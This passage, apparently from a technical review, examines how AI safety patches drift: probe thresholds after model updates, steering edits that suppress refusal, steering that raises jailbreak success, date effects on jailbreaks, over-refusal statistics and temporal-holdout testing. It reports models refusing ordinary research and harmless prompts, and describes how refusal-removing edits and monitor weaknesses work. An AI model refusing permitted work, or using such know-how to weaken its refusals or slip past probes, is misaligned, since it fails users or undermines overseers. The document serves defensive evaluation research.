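The extra false alarms fall heavily on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After the first Mistral update, a middle-layer probe flagged 48.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5.3%. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) saw a similar change after moving probes from four base models to eight successors: four chat models and four distilled models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and Tsatsos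 concluded that developers can reuse such probes.

At their default threshold, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Nobody had set that threshold for a target false positive rate, so it was already a poor filter before the update. Tsatsos recommends setting a new threshold for each dataset.

Shire and Kim assume that a developer keeps using an old probe and threshold with a new model, but they do not claim that any company does this. A developer who trains a new probe for every release avoids the mismatch between probe and model but still has to set a new threshold.

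### Detecting the change from benign scores

Shire and Kim tested whether two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores, could explain these changes. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be their values before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ their values afterwards. In the two-moment model, each old score x becomes

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

and the modelled FPR is the share of these new values at or above T. The model keeps the shape of the old distribution and changes only its position and width.

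Predictions for the second phase were recorded before any of its test scores existed. The modelled change in false positive rate (FPR) was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. In many of those the FPR barely changed, which makes them easy to get right, but the share was still 77% among the 22 where it did change. Adjusting the mean alone got 41% of the 22 right, so the change in spread matters too. The calculation explains a change after the fact, since it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it reproduces.

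The estimated-rate check applies the same idea as an alarm. It needs benign prompts that the developer has stored, and no new labels. The developer scores them with the old and the new model, treats both sets of scores as normally distributed and computes

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. G estimates how many times higher the FPR is after the update. Shire and Kim averaged it over five training runs of the probe and raised an alarm if it was at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier example, where T was 2.33, the mean rose from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. There G is 6.4% divided by 1%, or 6.4, and the alarm goes off.

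They tried the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase, and judged it on benign prompts not used to compute G. "Damaged" means the FPR at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Check | Share of damaged cases caught | Share of undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated-rate check | 0.918 | 0.898 |
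| Counting the stored benign prompts at or above T | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |

The AUROC rule flagged only two of the 156 combinations, although about 103 were damaged. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, detected the most damaged combinations but also flagged nearly half of the undamaged ones, because scores can change without affecting the share above T.

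Counting flagged prompts worked about as well as using the formula. Both methods require running the same prompts through the new model, so a developer loses little by counting, which doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution.

About two-thirds of these combinations were damaged, which makes any alarm look more reliable than it would if damage were rarer. If only one update in ten did damage, about half of the estimated-rate check's alarms would be false, which is tolerable when the response to an alarm is a closer measurement. The results also varied between models. For Qwen2.5, few layers were damaged, and the check missed about two-thirds of them. Both the formula and the count use only benign prompts, so neither can measure how many attacks the filter now misses.

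### Realign the activations or move the threshold?

Duan reaches a different conclusion about repair from Shire and Kim. Duan prefers realignment, in which the developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. The developer then applies the frozen probe to the converted activations. This method needs no labels, but it needs the old model or its stored activations for those prompts.

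Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the gain came from matching the two models.

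Shire and Kim applied realignment to their own updates and checked the FPR. Duan does not say how the map was fitted, so Shire and Kim tried two methods. Ridge regression allows any linear map but favours small coefficients, and the Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. They tested nine first-phase cases, nine second-phase cases and nine fine-tuned models. With ridge regression, the FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With Procrustes, it missed by that much in 13: six in the first phase, four in the second and three among the fine-tuned models. The updates had not lowered AUROC, and it stayed high after realignment.

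Both sets of results can be right, because AUROC and the FPR are affected by different errors in the map. Suppose realignment restores the mean of every group of scores but shrinks all the scores to 85% of their old size. In the example with a threshold of 2.33, the FPR would drop from 1% to 0.3%, while AUROC would be the same as before the update. Under Duan's test, this would count as a full recovery. A developer who realigns a probe therefore still has to measure the FPR afterwards.

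Re-setting the threshold is simpler. The developer runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and sets the new T to the score that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 stored prompts, the FPR on other benign prompts averaged between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the nine first-phase cases. Fresh benign prompts from the same source worked equally well.

Those averages come from many repetitions, but a developer re-sets the threshold only once. By Berlin's rule, a single attempt with 1,000 prompts could still miss a 1% target by more than half a percentage point. This is a reason to store several thousand prompts, or tens of thousands if the target is 0.1%.

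Moving the threshold restores the FPR but not necessarily the TPR. After the first Mistral update, the old threshold caught 79% of harmful prompts, but only because it had become loose enough to block 15% of benign ones too. The re-set threshold caught 35%, slightly below the 40% caught before the update. In most of the other first-phase cases, the TPR stayed close to its old value or rose. A developer needs labelled harmful prompts to check the TPR, but can reuse old ones by scoring them with the new model. If the filter misses too many at the intended FPR, changing the threshold again won't help, and the developer has to realign the probe or train a new one.

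An operator might prefer to set the new threshold using live traffic, which is plentiful and current. Shire and Kim tried setting it so that the filter flagged the same share of all traffic as before the update. This worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update, with an FPR between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the extra attacks took up the fixed quota of flags and raised the threshold. The FPR fell to less than a third of its target, and the filter caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

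Recomputing the means and standard deviations that rescale the activations failed for a related reason. Half of the probe's training prompts were harmful, but very few prompts in ordinary traffic are. Recomputing on traffic with 1% harmful prompts gave FPRs of about 5 to 24 times the target and was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cases. Recomputing on the original half-harmful mix gave FPRs of 1.0 to 1.7 times the target.

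When several systems use the same score, a developer can recalibrate the score at each release so that the teams using it don't have to change their thresholds. Berlin's method does this by fitting a new map from raw scores to FPRs on benign samples. A converted score of 0.5 always corresponds to a 0.1% FPR, and 0.3 to a 1% FPR. In a test on card fraud, the FPR on transactions left out of the fitting was 1.02% for a 1% target and 0.1005% for a 0.1% target. Those transactions came from the same random split as the fitting data, and the test involved one model, so it shows only that the map is accurate when nothing has changed.

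Berlin justifies fitting to benign samples partly by assuming that they change slowly compared with attacks. That assumption is less safe for a chatbot, where thresholds set on curated prompts produced far too many false alarms on real users' prompts. Shire and Kim drew their stored prompts from the same collection as their test prompts, and the anonymous study they describe found that using prompts from a different population left the FPR off target. A developer who uses benign prompts stored in January to reset the threshold for a new model in July will get a 1% FPR on January's prompts. The new threshold accounts for the change of model, but not for anything users have started to ask since January.

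## Do steering and refusal tuning last?

Steering can stop working when developers fine-tune the steered model. In a study of five models, fine-tuning removed on average 69% of the effect of one steering edit, although the edit stayed almost intact in the weights. Refusal rates also shift between versions of a deployed model, and sometimes within a version. But none of the studies discussed below tested a steering vector or a tuned refusal rate on prompts written after the ones used to fit it. They show how these patches respond to a changed model, a new kind of attack or a changed setting, so how well the patches hold up over months of new traffic is still unknown from these studies.

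### How developers build a steering vector

Developers start with two sets of prompts, one that triggers a behaviour and one that doesn't. For refusal, these are harmful and harmless requests. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer and compute

v = (mean activation on the first set) − (mean activation on the second set)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction d of length 1. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, d might be (0.6, 0.8) and a prompt's activation might be (2, 1). The amount of the behaviour in that activation is then 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding d gives (2.6, 1.8) and raises the amount to 3. Subtracting 2d from the original activation gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the amount to zero.

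Adding a fixed vector has to happen while the model runs. Removing whatever amount of d each activation contains is a linear operation, so developers can instead do it once, in the weights. If W is a matrix whose output feeds into the activations, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − a d dᵀW

Setting a = 1 removes the direction completely, while a smaller a only weakens it. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the direction. The edited model needs no steering code, which is useful for developers who publish their weights.

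The direction, the layer and the strength all depend on past prompts. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) computed a direction at every layer for three of their models. They discarded directions that came from the last fifth of the layers or changed harmless answers too much, then kept the one that best suppressed refusal on held-out prompts. For the other two models, a program tried 200 combinations of direction and layer-by-layer strength, balancing refusals against changes to the answers on 100 harmless prompts. The held-out prompts came from the same collections as the fitting prompts, so they couldn't show whether these choices would suit later requests.

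### What fine-tuning undid

Glass and colleagues wrote two edits into the weights of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, one that suppressed refusal and one that shortened answers. They then trained the edited models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example answers, here 262,144 from a general instruction collection. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that a separate scoring model rates highly. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

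| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then SFT | Steered, then RLHF | Unsteered, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 94% |

They measured how much of the steering survived as

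preservation = (original rate − rate after training) / (original rate − steered rate)

A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means none of it did. The average was 0.31 after SFT and 0.98 after RLHF. Because this edit had removed a safety behaviour, its decay made the models refuse harmful requests again. A safety team would more often steer towards refusal, and the study doesn't show how long that effect would last.

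The 69% loss slightly overstates the decay, because SFT also made unsteered models refuse more often. Steered models refused 84 percentage points less often than unsteered ones before SFT and 33 points less often after it, so 39% of the effect survived by this measure.

Only about 0.1% of the SFT examples, roughly 260, were refusals. Glass and colleagues conclude that steering decays when the training data conflict with it. The results for steering toward shorter answers fit this only partly. Little in the data conflicted with brevity, and the three Llama models kept all of the effect, but Qwen3 lost 71% of it and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen3's answers were short to begin with, so its loss was about ten tokens, while SOLAR's answers went from 72 tokens back to 128. The comparison with RLHF can't show whether conflicting data cause the decay either, because SFT used different data, a learning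 rate ten times higher and more than twice as many steps. A direct test would vary the number of refusals in the training data and keep everything else the same.

Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of the 20 runs. It changed the weights along d about three times as much as along a random direction, but almost none of that change pointed back towards the original weights. The models must therefore have recovered their refusals by some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. A developer who confirms that the edit is still in the weights learns very little about whether it still works, and has to run the test again, as with a probe after fine-tuning.

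Glass and colleagues recommend steering at inference where possible, because a developer can then recompute the vector after each round of fine-tuning. But each recomputed vector is a new fit and needs its own test.

### Steering that changes safety by accident

A steering vector meant for one purpose can also change how a model handles harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models towards or away from nine traits, such as sycophancy and openness, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). They measured the attack success rate, the share of 100 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. Depending on the trait, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The change was typically under 15 points for plainly worded requests, but for some traits it was often over 30 when the request came in a simple jailbreak template.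 Scores on two general knowledge tests mostly moved by less than five points, so a capability test could easily miss the problem.

The vectors that raised attack success tended to point away from the model's refusal direction. With one of the templates, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models, though almost none in the smallest. Li, Fastowski and colleagues then removed the overlap from each vector v by computing

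v − (v · r) r

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. This reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. The overlap is thus a good predictor of which vectors are dangerous, but removing it repairs only a small part of the damage. One possible reason is that refusal depends on several directions. Another is that later layers rebuild the part that the correction removed.

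Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, proposed a stronger correction. Their program searches for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful prompts, rather than starting from the known refusal direction. The correction must keep the steered trait close to its original strength and must not increase refusals of harmless prompts. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three traits and seven kinds of attack.

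| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The correction was fitted on plain requests and three fixed attack templates. It also held up against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, three attacks that were not in the fitting data and that search automatically for wording that works. At the highest steering strength on Qwen2.5-14B, the original vector raised AutoDAN's success rate by 47.7 points and the corrected one raised it by 1.4. Across all models, strengths and attacks, the corrected vectors raised attack success by at most 4.6 points. But they also increased refusals of safe prompts in XSTest by up to 3.2 points compared with the unsteered model.

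This is good evidence that the correction doesn't depend on the wording of the three templates. But it isn't a temporal holdout, because the papers that introduced these attacks all date from 2023 and 2024, and the unseen attacks are hardly newer than the ones used for fitting. The models also stayed the same, so the results don't show whether the correction would survive the kind of fine-tuning that Glass and colleagues tried.

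### Two prompt sets that both age

Developers usually tune refusals on a set of harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. They try several settings and might choose the one that refuses the most harmful requests while refusing no more than, say, 5% of the harmless ones. The chosen setting is therefore fitted to both sets, as the January threshold was fitted to January's benign prompts.

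The harmless set stops being useful once models answer nearly everything in it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest. That is one to seven refusals across its 250 safe prompts, too few to distinguish one good setting from another. The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer set. The newer sets were also written to be difficult, so age isn't the only difference. Still, a developer who looked only at XSTest would conclude that needless refusals had almost disappeared.

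Sets of harmful test prompts also become less useful over time. In the same study, models refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of the harmful prompts, so there is little left to measure for the strictest models. Attackers also change their wording, and companies change what they forbid, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026.

Even the method of counting refusals can go out of date. A common shortcut is to search each answer for stock phrases such as an apology. This gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge that assessed the answers found 20.9%. The shortcut's figure was higher because the model often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the shortcut gave 7.0% and the judge 11.5%.

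A single refusal rate can also combine the effects of several patches. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retuning the model's own refusals would not change the classifier's blocks, which make up about three-quarters of the total.

### The same prompts under another date

Many open models receive a hidden introduction to every conversation, and software automatically inserts the current date into it. The same test can therefore send a different prompt each day. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured the effect of changing only this date.

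They reran 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. With that date, every one worked again and produced exactly the same answer. With eight other randomly chosen dates from 2024 to 2026, between 15% and 32% failed. The effect of changing the date depended heavily on the type of attack. Across plausible dates, 58% to 93% of DeepInception attacks still worked, compared with 81% to 93% of ReNeLLM attacks. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, only 10% to 16% of successful jailbreaks failed.

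More than half of the stored jailbreaks failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them. The model did not become safer on other dates. The researchers had selected prompts that worked on one particular date, and any small change will push some borderline cases back to failure. They did not test whether jailbreaks that failed in April would work on another day. Changing the date is not unusually disruptive, since changing only the number of prompts processed together made nine jailbreaks fail in a pilot with 32 of them.

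This can mislead anyone who tests a refusal patch by rerunning old jailbreaks. A developer who stores the attacks that succeed in January and tries them again in July may see up to a third of them fail and mistakenly credit the patch. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date and recording it with every result. None of the eleven evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default.

Needless refusals were much steadier. On 100 safe prompts from XSTest, no plausible date changed any of the six models' refusal rates by a statistically significant amount, though a test with only 100 prompts could have missed small changes. Unrealistic dates sometimes did change the rates significantly. Llama-3.2-3B refused 6% of the prompts on the baseline date, but 18% with a date in 1963 and 22% with one in 1941.

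The date also affected probes that watched Llama-3.2-3B for harmful requests. Zahran and colleagues set each probe's threshold for a 1% FPR on one date, then kept it fixed. On nine ordinary dates, the average FPR in the deeper half of the model stayed between 0.7% and 1.3%. The eight dates from 2024 to 2026 that changed the model's output most were all in mid-December or mid-January. On these, the FPR fell to about half the intended 1%, and the logistic probes missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts, up from 2.4%. With the 1963 date, the FPR rose to between 10% and 12%. The researchers chose the deeper layers after seeing the results, so the exact averages are less certain than the direction of the change.

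### Refusals in deployed models

Outsiders can't see when a company retunes a commercial model, but they can send it the same requests repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to do this. About every two weeks from July to September 2025, it prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. It used the same version of each page every time, so edits to the pages couldn't have caused a change in refusals.

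Some changes were abrupt. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. The percentages make the changes sound larger than they were, since the rise for abortion came from just two pages.

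Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so Dai and colleagues repeated some of the abortion requests 100 times with GPT-4.1. It refused the "History of abortion" page every time and never refused an unrelated control page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular checks. The researchers concluded that refusals had probably increased, but they had no similar repeats from before the change, so they couldn't measure the increase precisely.

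AI Watchman can show that refusals changed, but not which patch changed. A new model, a retuned filter and a different hidden instruction would all look the same from outside. OpenAI assembles the full prompt on its own servers, so an outside auditor can't control or record any date OpenAI adds. Many of the refusals also had little to do with safety, since about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text.

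Refusal rates fell between some model versions and rose between others. OpenAI said that GPT-5 would refuse less than its predecessors, and AI Watchman measured overall refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which asked models to answer as people from different social groups, needless refusals fell in later Llama models but rose in Gemma 2. On a different set of prompts, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a small rise between two Llama generations, from 6.6% to 8.6%. It concluded that refusal behaviour differs more between model families than between generations of one family.

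Biology shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 requests for help with protein design. Some concerned ordinary human proteins and others concerned dangerous pathogens or toxins. They scored each model as

J = share of dangerous-target requests refused − share of ordinary requests refused

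J was 65% lower for Opus 4.7 than for the earlier versions, but the model was no better at refusing requests about dangerous targets, which suggests that it refused more ordinary research. All three versions refused every time on a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, so a developer who checked only those would have seen no change. J is an imperfect measure of safety, because the requests about dangerous targets also described legitimate research. A filter outside the model produced all of Claude's refusals of the 15 harmful requests, so the fall in J may come from a change to the filter rather than to the model.

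These audits test changing models on fixed prompts. Testing whether a refusal setting or steering vector lasts as traffic changes would require keeping the patched model fixed and running it on newer prompts. The closest published test is still by Piet and colleagues, who applied a frozen jailbreak detector to data from later months. Related fields have the same gap. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation, and only one focused on drift.

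## How is a temporal holdout built for a patch?

If the stored prompts have dates, a developer can test whether a patch lasts without waiting for new prompts, by fitting the patch to the older prompts and testing it on the newer ones. Splitting the data by date is easy. Most mistakes happen when information crosses the split in some other way, such as through a label that arrived late or a test prompt that also appears in the fitting data.

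The evidence and most of the rules below come from network security, malware detection, lending and forecasting. The method carries over to AI safety filters, but none of the experiments tested one, so the effect sizes may not.

### What a random holdout hides

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested the same network-attack detectors on both kinds of holdout. The data are records of individual connections captured over five days. To target an FPR of 1%, Zaro set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on about 20,000 benign connections.

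| Detector | FPR, random holdout | FPR, temporal holdout | TPR, random holdout | TPR, temporal holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.0% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| XGBoost | 1.0% | 1.4% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Small neural network | 1.0% | 1.6% | 99.9% | 96.2% |

The thresholds appeared to give exactly the intended false-alarm rate on the random holdout, but the rate was 40% to 60% higher than intended on later traffic from the same few days. By Berlin's rule, a threshold set on 20,000 independent samples should give a false-alarm rate within about 14% of its target, so sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation. The TPRs are less certain. Zaro split each attack family at its own date, so the detectors may have trained on some attacks that came after part of the test traffic.

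A random holdout is easier partly because the fitting data surround each test item in time. A test prompt from March has neighbours from both February and April in the fitting data, while a deployed patch only has February. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how much the direction matters. They trained a separate small language model on each year of three collections of web text, then tested every model on every year. For a model trained on year s and tested on year t, they computed

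excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L is the model's prediction error. Subtracting L(t, t), the error of a model trained on the test year itself, allows for some years being harder to predict than others. The excess loss grew with the distance between the years, and it was larger when the training year came first. A random holdout averages over both directions, but a deployed patch always faces the harder one.

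Random holdouts can also favour the wrong option. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared two methods for classifying satellite images. They were almost tied on images from the training period, at 32.8% and 32.5% accuracy, but on later images the first scored 21.3% and the second 27.1%. Liu's click models were usually better calibrated on a random holdout than on later days.

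### Three rules from malware detection

Malware researchers have already worked out rules for this kind of test. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-examined published detectors of Android malware using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. It compared the usual test, cross-validation, with training on 2014 and testing on the next two years. Cross-validation divides the data at random into ten parts and tests each part with a detector trained on the other nine. An extended version, also titled *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps, with test data up to 2018. The table shows F1, which combines TPR and precision.

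| Study | Detector | Cross-validation | Trained on 2014, tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Some of the difference may come from the amount of training data, since in cross-validation the detectors trained on apps from every year. Still, a developer relying on cross-validation would have expected far better results than the detectors achieved on later apps.

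Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each test period, the benign and malicious items must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malicious items in the test data must be close to the real share, which they estimated at about 10% for Android apps.

Breaking the second rule lets a detector learn to recognise dates instead of malware, for example because newer apps use newer Android functions. This error can raise or lower a score. In the 2018 study, mismatched dates raised MaMaDroid's F1 from 0.32 to 0.65, while in the larger dataset of Kan and colleagues, they lowered Drebin's from 0.47 to 0.30. A safety team breaks this rule if it tests a filter on this month's harmless prompts and a jailbreak collection from 2023.

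The third rule matters most for measures that depend on the base rate, such as precision and F1. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained Drebin on data that were 90% malware, its F1 on later apps was 0.45 if 10% of those apps were malware and 0.94 if 90% were.

The researchers also divided the test period into months and summarised the monthly results as the Area Under Time:

AUT = 1 / (N − 1) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1}) / 2

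where f_k is the score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. So do scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which is a good reason to publish the monthly scores as well.

### A correction tested within one year

A study can span several years without testing its correction on later data. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, corrected a model that predicts mortgage defaults. They trained the original model on American loans from the second quarter of 2006, before the financial crisis, and a new model on loans from the second quarter of 2010. They then fitted 16 simple rules that adjust the old model's scores to match the new model's scores on the 2010 loans.

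The correction worked well on the data they used. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, for instance, 2.77% defaulted in 2010, while the old model predicted 2.4%. One rule corrects this underestimate by lowering the old model's rating of these borrowers.

However, Lesnik and Schäfer tested the correction on a random holdout from the 2010 data. The four-year gap is between the original model and the correction, so the correction was not tested on later data. Their main aim was to explain what the crisis had changed, and a random holdout is adequate for that. A lender who wanted to use the correction in 2011 would need to test it on loans made after the second quarter of 2010. The overall default rate had fallen from 2.88% to 0.58% between the two samples, so there was little reason to expect the next year to resemble 2010.

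### Dating the data and choosing the test period

The first step is to record at least two dates for each prompt: when the user sent it and when its label became available. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predicting changes in networks, makes the same distinction. Suppose a user sends a prompt on 20 June and a reviewer labels it on 4 July. A patch fitted on 1 July could not have used that label, but a split based only on the sending date would include it in the fitting data. The developer should also record which version of the model was running and which policy the reviewer applied, since either can change.

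Some datasets lack the dates that a temporal holdout needs. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) includes intensive-care and online-learning records in which time is counted from the start of each patient's stay or each learner's activity, so they cannot be split by calendar date. Most jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' collection have simulated dates, which allow a split but may not show when attackers used each prompt.

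Software can enforce the cutoff at the origin. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting students' results, describes a program that removes everything dated after the origin from each data source before combining the sources. It also records the latest date that went into each group of inputs and stops if that date falls after the origin. Removing later data first matters because a combined record, such as a user's total number of blocked prompts, can include later events without showing their dates.

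The developer then decides how long the patch will stay in use and tests it over that whole period. If the company resets its threshold every three months, each test should cover the three months after the origin. Testing only the first week would miss most of the drift, and testing a full year would count failures from months when the patch would no longer be in use.

### Fitting everything before the origin

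The developer has to fit and choose everything using only data from before the origin, including the threshold, the length of the fitting window, any rescaling of the inputs and the choice between competing patches. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls setting a threshold on the test period data snooping, because a real detector would not have that information before deployment.

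The choice between patches is the easiest part of a temporal holdout to overlook. Suppose a developer tries five useless patches, and each has an independent 50% chance of looking helpful in the test period. The chance that at least one looks helpful is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Reporting only the best of the five would be misleading, even if the developer had fitted each one properly on earlier data.

A temporal holdout should use three periods instead of two: one to fit the candidates, a later one to choose between them, and a still later one for the final test. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) applies this to financial markets. Each of its five tests uses at least 756 trading days for training, 126 for setting thresholds and 126 for testing, with gaps between the periods. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*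 (2026) adds that researchers should use the same forecast origins for every method and report any they left out. Otherwise a developer could leave out a month with poor results without anyone noticing.

### Leaving a gap for late labels

If reviewers need two weeks to label a prompt, a patch fitted on 1 July can use only prompts sent before about 17 June. The test should also exclude prompts from the two weeks before the fitting date, or the patch will have fresher data than it would in real use. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, similarly notes that for forecasts made h periods ahead, the outcomes for the last h − 1 training rows would not have been known when the forecast was made. Its program can remove those rows but does not do so automatically.

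The right gap length depends on the inputs as well as the labels. The market study requires a gap longer than the sum of the history behind each input (60 trading days), the forecast horizon (20) and the time needed to confirm an event (about 7). That sum is about 87 days, and the study used 140. A filter that reads one prompt at a time needs a gap that covers only the labelling delay. A filter that also scores a user's previous 30 days would need a gap of more than 44 days, given the same two-week delay, to keep the fitting and test inputs from overlapping.

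Too long a gap makes the patch older than it would be in practice and can exaggerate the decay. The developer could also adjust the gap until the result looks good. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) therefore fixes the length before the evaluation and does not tune it.

Labels can also change after they arrive. Antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to stabilize, which is one reason Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016. Miller et al. (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, distinguish labels available at the time of training from those that became available only later. If a reviewer labeled a jailbreak harmless in June and a colleague corrected the label in September, a patch with a July origin should be fitted with the June label and scored with the September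 one.

### Removing copies

A test prompt that closely resembles a fitting prompt shows little about how the patch handles anything new. Before splitting the data, Zaro removed about 385,000 of 2.1 million connections, nearly all of them exact copies of others. Jailbreaks also require removing near-copies, because attackers change a few words and reuse the rest. A developer can group prompts with very similar embeddings, then remove test prompts that share a group with a fitting prompt.

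Splitting by date does not remove these links. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, 75% of loans and 52% of hospital stays had records on both sides of a time-based split. For mortgages, the overlap still affected the results after a calendar split, with or without a gap.

Whether to remove all the copies depends on what the test is meant to measure. Attackers reuse old jailbreaks, and users send the same harmless greetings every day. A test without copies measures how the patch handles new prompts, but it misrepresents the overall false positive rate if repeated prompts are a large share of benign traffic. The developer can report results both with and without the copies.

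In Zaro's temporal holdout, every attack family also appeared in training, and the detectors caught at least 96% of the attacks. When Zaro kept the same split by date but left one family at a time out of training, the random forest caught an average of 70% of the missing family's attacks, XGBoost 37% and the neural network 18%. A temporal holdout that contains only familiar attacks can therefore make a filter look much safer than it is.

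### Comparing the two systems at several origins

The developer runs the patched and unpatched systems on the same test items and records the difference. Both systems get the same difficult prompts, so much of the month-to-month variation cancels out. Thomas and colleagues saw a related effect when they predicted the monthly scores of 19 language models. Predictions from the latest score were more accurate than predictions from the average of all past scores, but they didn't help pick the best model. Much of the error was common to all the models and so didn't affect their ranking.

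Pairing can also reduce labelling work. If a patch lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, the two systems differ only on prompts that score between those values. Labelling just those prompts is enough to count the extra attacks caught and the extra harmless prompts blocked.

The test needs several origins, because the result from any one may depend on an unusual month. At each origin, the developer refits the patch by the same rule, freezes it and scores it over its intended period of use. Each origin may produce a different threshold, so the test evaluates the rule for setting thresholds, not the threshold the company will install. If the company expects to update the underlying model while the patch is in use, some test periods should include an update.

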